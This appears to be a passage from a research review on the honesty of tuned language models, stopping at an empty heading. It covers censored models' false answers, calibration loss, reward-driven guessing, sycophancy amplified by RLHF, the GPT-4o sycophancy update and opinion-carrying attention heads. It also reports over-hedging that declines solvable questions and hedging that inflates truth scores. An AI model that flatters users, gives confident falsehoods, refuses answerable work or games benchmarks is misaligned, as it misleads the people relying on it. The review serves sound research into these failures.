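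Plain-text completion and example answers also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed all the falsehoods from any model.

The success of the "Unbiased AI" document is strong evidence that the choice of character matters. The weights did not change, and the document contained no new facts about Xinjiang, only a different speaker. But other results suggest that the improvement did not always come from encouraging honesty. Ordinary chat examples unrelated to truthfulness also made the answers more honest, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instruction data. Casademunt and colleagues think that some methods work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. When they trained on the same general questions with answers written by DeepSeek, honesty fell. DeepSeek's style may have been evidence of a censored assistant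 even on harmless topics, but they did not test this.

The censored models were also good at recognising their own false answers when the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, doing almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. But when the researchers asked the smaller Qwen directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated statements also distinguished the true answers from the false ones, which suggests that the models still represented the difference.

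Marks and colleagues describe how a model could mislead users without simulating a character who lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is deceived although neither character is lying. A censored model could similarly write as a state newspaper when a question mentions Tiananmen, and as a fact-checker when someone asks it to judge the answer. Truth probes can't rule out this kind of switching, because role-play training barely changes the readings of truth probes.

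### Questions that careful writers get wrong

An unbiased writer and a model that reports what it represents as true would give the same answers on censored topics. They would also agree on nearly every question in TruthfulQA, whose answer key comes from careful writers. To tell whether a tuned model is speaking as a careful writer or reporting what it represents as true, researchers need questions that careful writers get wrong.

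Suppose that a respected atlas misprints the height of a mountain. Careful writers copy the atlas and are right only 10% of the time, while hikers, some of whom have read the sign at the summit, are right 30% of the time. If tuning raises the weight of the careful writers from 0.3 to 0.9, as in the earlier example, the probability of a true answer falls from

$$0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.24$$

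to

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.12$$

A model that has learned to report what it represents as true could do better than careful writers who repeat the atlas's figure, provided that it represents the correct height. It might do so if its training text also included the original survey measurements, so researchers would have to check with a probe before tuning. If the probe indicates that the model represents the correct height as true, but the tuned model still gives the atlas's figure, the model is imitating careful writers. If the tuned model gives the correct height, it has done something those writers did not. If the probe indicates that the model represents the atlas's figure as true, the model would give that figure under either account, so its answer can't show which account is right.

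Joshi and colleagues accept the related prediction that a model can't generalise truthfully to contexts where its training data contains no true statements. In practice, researchers rely on careful writers too, so they rarely know which accepted answers are wrong. They could use errors that experts corrected after the model's training data was collected, as long as that data already contained the evidence against them. They could also build an artificial world like the one with the operators, but include some equations that record the results of counting objects. The reliable agents could then be wrong about one operator, and the model could detect the error from those equations.

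Researchers can also use questions that careful writers answer correctly but the model can't, such as the minor novelist's birthday. A model that imitates a biographer should give a date, while one that reports only what it represents as true would have to answer "I don't know."

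## Do tuned models hedge more, and at the right moments?

Tuned models express doubt more often than base models in some settings, but often about the wrong questions. Tuning usually raises the probability a model assigns to its answers, including false ones, and makes the confidence it states less accurate too. Developers can change this by rewarding "I don't know" above a wrong answer, which teaches models to decline mostly when they would have been wrong.

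### Hedging that raises the score

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true. Evans and colleagues point out that a model could therefore get a perfect truth score without answering a single question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Its score then depends on whether it declines to answer half of them, and which half:

| | Right | "No comment" | Wrong | Truth score |
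|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% |
| Declines 50 at random | 20 | 50 | 30 | 70% |
| Declines the 50 it is least sure of | 35 | 50 | 15 | 85% |

Declining to answer questions at random adds 30 points to the model's truth score, but the model still gets only 40% of its remaining answers right. If it instead declines the questions where its confidence is lowest, it gets 70% of the remaining answers right. A model that hedges at the right moments should show a similar rise in accuracy on the questions it answers.

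A model can also hedge at length without declining to answer. Evans and colleagues found that the early tuned models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave more disclaimers than their predecessors, some appropriate and some bogus. A bogus disclaimer in InstructGPT's style would be that the danger of a falling penny is hard to determine because it depends on the wind and the angle of impact, when neither factor makes the question hard to settle. Such hedges can fool an automatic judge, but users can't judge from them how likely the model is to be wrong.

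### Calibration before and after tuning

A model's token probabilities can express doubt even when its words don't. If the model is well calibrated, answers that it gives with 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

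$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For example, a model that is 90% confident in a group of answers and right on 70% of them has a gap of 20 percentage points for that group.

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that post-training had worsened the model's calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched its accuracy, but they matched much less closely after reinforcement learning.

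Kalai and colleagues, who reprint those plots, explain why pretraining favours calibration. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to each answer in a group, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering the probability to 60% would cut its average loss on them from 0.696 to 0.673, so training should make that correction if it is easy to learn. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for whole answers, showing that a model is perfectly calibrated over the meanings of its answers exactly when no such correction would reduce its loss.

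Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should also favour calibration, at least on questions like those in its training data. Preference training has a different objective, so there is less reason to expect calibration from it. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

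Calibration can suffer even without tuning. Base models became underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, probably because they couldn't predict their final answer before working it out.

### Wrong answers with 95% confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the mistakes that models make with high confidence. They asked five base models and their tuned versions 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. They defined a model's confidence in an answer of $T$ tokens as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

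$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

The table shows how many wrong answers had a $\bar{p}$ of at least 0.95, and what share they made up of all answers with that much confidence:

| | Wrong, base | Wrong, tuned | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
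| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

After tuning, the models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors, partly because they gave more confident answers of every kind, including correct ones. The last two columns account for that. A three-token answer can meet the threshold with a probability of 0.95 for each token, which gives a joint probability of only 0.86, so even a well-calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of such answers. Three of the five tuned models had error rates well above that.

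Huang and colleagues also tested tuned models without the chat template, to separate its effect from that of the new weights. With the template, the tuned Mistral 7B made 25.9 times as many confident errors as its base model. Without it, the tuned model made 13.7 times as many. The ratio fell from 35.4 to 6.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 10.0 to 4.1 for Qwen3 8B. The template therefore contributed a lot, but the new weights had a large effect without it.

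These multiples are only rough, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The Mistral base model made 97 confident errors in the main comparison and 63 in the template test, while the multiple for Qwen3 8B fell from 35.4 to 10.0. Tuning lowered every model's accuracy in the main comparison but raised it in a breakdown by dataset. The prompts also differed, since the base models' prompt included two answered questions, while the tuned models without the template received only the question. Still, confident errors rose sharply in every count.

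Confident errors also rose at each stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. The base model made 63, the instruction-tuned version 258, the version after DPO 621, and the final version, trained with verifiable rewards, 852. So instruction tuning preserved calibration less well here than one might expect from the theory, perhaps because its training examples had little in common with trivia about obscure people.

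Huang and colleagues then looked for the layers where the confidence arises. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the activations at every layer, to measure the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. In Mistral 7B, the gap stayed near zero through about the first 85% of the layers, then grew to more than four points. But they examined only answers that ended with high confidence, and the gap grew in the same way for right and wrong answers and for base and tuned models. The result therefore shows where confident answers form, but not what tuning changed.

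### Asking the model how sure it is

There is a good reply to all of this, which is that token probabilities no longer express belief after RLHF. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 80% of them and answer B for the rest. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 80%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.2. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy under RLHF multiplies the odds of A by

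$$e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.1} \approx 403$$

The odds rise from 4:1 to about 1,600:1, so the model answers A more than 99.9% of the time. That is sensible when it has to choose one answer. It could still truthfully report that it was 80% sure, but researchers have to ask how sure it is to find out whether it would.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both kinds of confidence in six pairs of base and tuned models, using exam questions with four options. They also gave the tuned models the base models' plain prompt, which makes theirs a cleaner test of the template. The average calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

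| | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Confidence stated as a percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Confidence stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

The calibration of stated confidence also got worse, so the change in what token probabilities mean can't fully explain the loss of calibration. Most of the loss came from the weights, and a smaller part came from the template.

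The method partly explains why the errors for stated confidence are so large. The researchers presented each of the four options as the answer and asked the model to rate its confidence in that answer, so three of every four ratings were for wrong answers that the model might never have chosen. Its stated confidence could be more accurate for answers it would give itself.

However, the method revealed a bias toward answers in the assistant's turn. When the researchers moved the same answer to the user's turn, the tuned models' confidence in it fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure, and calibration improved. This fits Chan and colleagues' point that the assistant's turn in tuning data always contains a successful answer. For a model trained on such data, an answer's appearance in that turn is good statistical evidence that the answer is right.

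Researchers disagree about whether tuned models' stated confidence is more accurate than their token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one is more accurate can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers. Everyday hedges like "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence either, according to research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026).

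### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing gives it a better expected score even when $p$ is 1 in 365. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

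Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering and should decline, while one that is 90% sure expects 0.6 points and should answer.

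Developers who compete on ordinary benchmarks have a reason to train models to guess, because a cautious model would score lower than an equally knowledgeable one that guesses. Benchmarks don't train models directly, though, and a developer could reward caution while still reporting ordinary benchmark scores.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied similar arithmetic to training. It gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability $p$, the expected reward for answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so saying "I don't know" has the higher expected reward when $p$ is below 50%.

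The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one sample is wrong, another is "I don't know" and none is right. A binary reward gives −1 to everything except a right answer, so the two get the same score and training favors neither. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores higher than the wrong answer and becomes more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, "I don't know" falls below the average and becomes less likely.

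Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already tuned model, on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG. They also tried instruction tuning, both on correct answers alone and with "I don't know" as the answer to any question that the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. With retrieved documents in the prompt, the percentages on the test questions were:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
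|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Instruction tuning, correct answers only | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Instruction tuning with "I don't know" | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The binary reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated "I don't know". Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 20 points and right answers by only about four. Declining at random would have lost about 14 points of right answers. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time.

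Training a model to hedge can make it decline questions it could have answered. A model instruction-tuned to reply "I don't know" was tested on grade-school maths problems, which were not part of the training. It declined 91% of them, although it had solved 83% before that training. With the three-way reward, the model declined fewer than 3% and solved 85%. Imitating examples of doubt had apparently taught the model to decline questions in general, while the reward taught it to decline more selectively.

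The reward for declining controls how cautious the model becomes. If it is $a$, the model should decline when its chance of being right is below $(1+a)/2$. In tests on CRAG, the results were:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Decline below | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4 | 26.9 | 57.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7 | 15.8 | 50.5 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for declining to answer works best, but their truthfulness score uses the same scheme, subtracting wrong answers from right ones and giving nothing for declining. If each "I don't know" earned half a point, the most cautious of these models would score highest, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward for declining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

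Training models to abstain does not always work this well. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on questions about when things happened and found that they still answered too many unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning helped on the easier set of questions, but on the harder set it made the model answer more of the questions it should have declined.

A reward can improve stated confidence too. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. After this training, the model gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers, but it also became more cautious about its right ones.

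### Do the hedges follow the model's internal uncertainty?

A model's activations often contain a useful estimate of whether it will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen2.5 7B base model each question 50 times to measure how often it answered correctly. A probe on its activations predicted that frequency with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state, but the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

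Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't express it in its stated confidence. The angle between the two probes is weak evidence for this on its own, because they trained the probes on different prompts. They provide stronger evidence by reading the internal estimate with one probe and steering the model's stated confidence to match it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

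The mismatch was already present in a base model, and tuning did not remove it. Stated confidence averaged about 88% in the tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it was high whether or not the models were likely to be right. Steering the tuned Llama with a confidence direction taken from its base model could lower its stated confidence to 11% or raise it to 96%, so the direction still affected stated confidence after tuning.

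Huang and colleagues found that the internal signal can also persist through heavy preference training. They trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones when the model had given both with at least 95% confidence. At the best layer, the probes ranked 81% of pairs correctly in the Mistral base model and 80% after ten passes of DPO. Yet tuned models used such signals poorly when asked to. In one test with equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers, telling the model to reply "I do not know" if unsure removed only 5.6% of the wrong answers but 35% of the right ones.

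Tuning seems to connect some internal signals of doubt to the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in a Gemma 2 base model that respond to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the chat version made it decline almost every question, and removing the feature made it decline far fewer. The chat model had apparently learned to use a signal that existed before tuning. But the connection is loose. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unfamiliar names, and the model declined only 132 of them without steering, compared with 316 with it.

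Sometimes a tuned model declines to answer for reasons unrelated to doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions, and models chose it even for questions they answered correctly without it. They chose the extra option almost as often when it was a random word such as "Triangular". In Olmo 3 7B, the extra option's score rose sharply in the last eight layers, and by more than twice as much in the instruction-tuned version as in the base model. The tuned model had probably learned that a third option is usually a way to decline to answer, and chose it whether or not it was unsure.

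Tuned models therefore hedge in only some of the cases where their internal states are uncertain. Certain cues, such as an unfamiliar name or an extra answer option, trigger hedging, but a more general internal signal that an answer is likely to be wrong often does not. The success of the three-way reward suggests that models can learn to decline much more selectively when training rewards them for it.

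## Does rewarding agreement bring falsehoods back?

Rewarding agreement can bring falsehoods back when the user believes them. A tuned model that answers a question correctly will often switch to a false answer after the user suggests it, and training on people's preferences can make this more common. But base models also follow claims in their prompts, and instruction tuning alone can teach a model to concede when a user objects, so rewarded agreement is only part of the cause.

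### Did base models already agree with users?

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions about politics, philosophy and language research, each after a short biography of a user with a view on the question. Larger models chose the answer that matched the user's view more often. A pretrained model with no RLHF agreed with the user about as often as the RLHF models did. This was surprising because nothing in the prompt showed that the assistant would side with the user, so a well-calibrated predictor of text should have spread its probability across the answers.

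The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the language-research test on OpenAI's models in 2023. The base models agreed with the user about half the time, as expected by chance. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed more than 90% of the time. Tuning did not always have this effect, since the older text-davinci-001 agreed only about 60% of the time.

One suggestion was that Anthropic's zero-step model was not a pure base model, because Anthropic usually began with context distillation, which trains a model to respond as if its prompt contained a polite assistant's dialogues. But Perez replied that the paper had not used context distillation. Differences in the prompt's ending and in the scoring also explained little, so the cause may lie in the pretraining text. Yao and colleagues, who review the dispute, also cite a 2023 study of Google's PaLM in which large base models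 were sycophantic and instruction tuning made them more so.

Yao and colleagues argue that the two sides measured different behaviours. They ran factual multiple-choice questions on 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, and inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" either before the question or after the model had answered. For a claim placed before the question, they measured how far the model's own answer $\hat a$ led the suggested answer $x$, and how much of that lead the claim $s$ removed:

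$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p(\hat a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

The model switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of 2.1. A push of 1 cuts the odds from 8:1 to about 3:1, so the model keeps its answer. If the probabilities had started at 40% and 30%, the same push would have changed its answer.

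Claims that an answer was correct shifted every base model's preference toward that answer. Ten comparisons of which kind of claim had more effect (for example, a professor's statement or an unreliable stranger's) gave the same result before and after tuning in 196 of 200 cases. Tuning made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the others two to twenty times larger, so tuned models changed their answers less often than their base versions, even when claims shifted their preferences just as much. Some of the shift had nothing to do with agreement, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't say that B is correct but had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

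Objections after the answer had the opposite effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers, but every tuned checkpoint dropped more of them than its base did. The released models gave up over half of the answers they held least firmly. If the user instead proposed a specific wrong answer after the model had answered, the tuned models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

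Rewarding agreement can't be the whole explanation for this. In Tülu 3, the version with only instruction tuning gave way most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every training stage. Example conversations in which an assistant apologises and corrects itself could teach a model to give way even without a reward for agreement, though Yao and colleagues did not trace the behaviour to particular training data.

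Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, put more of the blame on tuning. They tried seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, wrong worked examples and a faked earlier answer from the model itself. The number of correct answers that switched to the wrong option was:

| | Base | Tuned |
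|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, so a base model that answered few neutral questions correctly would also show few switches. This may partly explain the contrast with Yao and colleagues, who found that base models switched more readily when a claim came before the question. Qwen's base model is again the exception, and its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter and partly generate its pretraining data.

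### What people reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also repeated users' misattributions of famous poems, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

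To find out whether preference data encourages this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a model of the human choices:

$$p(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if reply $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But a single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer a reply by at most about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful replies.

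A reply that matches the user's beliefs may also be correct, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a preference for falsehood. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They had a language model grade replies in three preference datasets and subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. In percentage points, the differences were:

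| | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

How strongly people's recorded preferences favor agreement depends heavily on how a developer collects them. In Anthropic's data, people preferred agreement mostly where it was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts, the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid claims about morals and relationships. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries showed almost no preference for agreement.

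Even appropriate agreement in the data can lead a reward model to reward falsehoods. If most of the users' claims are true, it may learn that agreement is good, and then reward agreeing with the user who believes in the deadly penny.

### How training amplifies a small preference

A six-point preference looks too weak to make a model repeat falsehoods. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation can enlarge it. They start from the best possible policy under RLHF, which reweights the base policy's answers:

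$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

In their notation, $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. It is the inverse of the $\beta$ in the earlier RLHF formula, which was the penalty strength, so a penalty strength of 0.1 corresponds to $\beta = 10$ here.

Now let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the probability of agreement is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the original probability gives

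$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when the agreeing answers tend to have the larger weights $e^{\beta r}$. If the base model agrees with probability $p$, the change can also be written as

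$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the base model nearly always corrects the user, because training then has few agreeing answers to amplify.

If every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correcting one, and $\beta = 1$, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 30% of the time will then agree 54% of the time, but one that agreed 2% of the time will reach only 5%. So a model that is sure of its answer regardless of the user's view will still usually correct the user.

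That protection has limits. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, roughly the size of the largest single-feature effect in Anthropic's data. In the standard reward model this is a reward gap of $\log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24$. The resulting rates of agreement are:

| Before training | Gap 1, $\beta = 1$ | Gap 0.24, $\beta = 1$ | Gap 0.24, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 35% | 83% |
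| 2% | 5% | 3% | 19% |

Strong optimisation can make a slight preference dominate the model's behaviour. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, so the last column is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

A few very appealing answers can make a model agree more often even when agreement gets less reward on average. Suppose correcting answers all get a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers get −1 and the other 10% are appealing enough to get 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that agreed 30% of the time would drop to 29%. With $\beta = 1$, it would rise to 50%, because the most appealing answers would get a weight of $e^3$, or about 20.

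The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that raters may prefer the agreeing answer because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. A rater who thinks the penny is deadly would presumably also mark down the right answer to a neutral question, so this bias could preserve misconceptions even when no user states one.

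To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a user's false belief or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the falsehood and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. This helps explain why preference training can reduce misconceptions overall and still increase sycophancy on many prompts. However, the model was told whether to agree or correct, so its answers may differ from those it would write without such instructions.

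Researchers tested the prediction with best-of-$N$ sampling, a method also used in WebGPT that keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. As $N$ grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version it started from.

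Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above the base model's level is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the first example this penalty equals 1, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at its original 30% without reducing it. The result is proved but not tested in a training experiment, and using the penalty would require a detector that recognises both a false belief and an endorsement of it. Other researchers have built such penalties from probes.

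### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

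OpenAI missed the sycophancy in testing partly because its tests relied on similar signals. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the model anyway. It has since promised to add one.

This is good real-world evidence that a reward for approval can produce agreement, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the effect of each. The account also concerns flattery and emotional validation more than factual errors, so we can't tell from it how many extra falsehoods the model endorsed.

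### How an opinion changes the answer inside the model

A sycophantic model might fail to retrieve the right answer, or the user's opinion might redirect a retrieval process that still works. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in three tuned models. They used science questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong after the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

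They compared this with a second change to the prompt that swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. If the right answer moved from D to B, the model also had to change its reply from D to B, but this time to keep giving the right answer. Both changes affect answer retrieval, but only the first involves an opinion.

The researchers then copied activations from the original prompt into each altered one, layer by layer, to see where this restored the original reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the letter swap began to affect the reply at layer 17, and the user's opinion at around layer 12, before the model had retrieved any answer.

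A small set of attention heads in those earlier layers carried the opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of them with their outputs from the original prompt cut sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy on prompts with a false opinion by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts by at most six points. The opinion was more spread out in the other two models.

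The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which the later retrieval heads use to look up the answer itself. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only slightly, while copying a retrieval head's output had about five times as much effect. Most of the same opinion heads also mattered when the user described the answer without naming it, as in "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

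To find out what tuning had changed, Chen, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama. The retrieval heads had almost the same effects in both models, with averages of 0.118 and 0.117 for the ten strongest. The ten opinion heads that were strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there but only 0.051 in the base model. Tuning had barely changed answer retrieval but had strengthened the opinion heads.

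The doubling probably overstates the change, because the researchers picked those ten heads for being strong after tuning. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the tuned model than in the base model. Only the tuned model had a chat template, which may also explain part of the difference. The opinion heads existed before tuning, which agrees with the finding that base models defer to claims in a prompt.

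Objections that name no answer, such as "Are you sure?", involved a largely different set of heads. Several of these heads encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it, so in these cases the model still contained information about the truth when it abandoned that answer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues' earlier finding that ordinary truth probes became worse at detecting sycophantic answers after tuning is also consistent with a change in how opinions and truth interact.

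### Two flaws in a sycophancy benchmark

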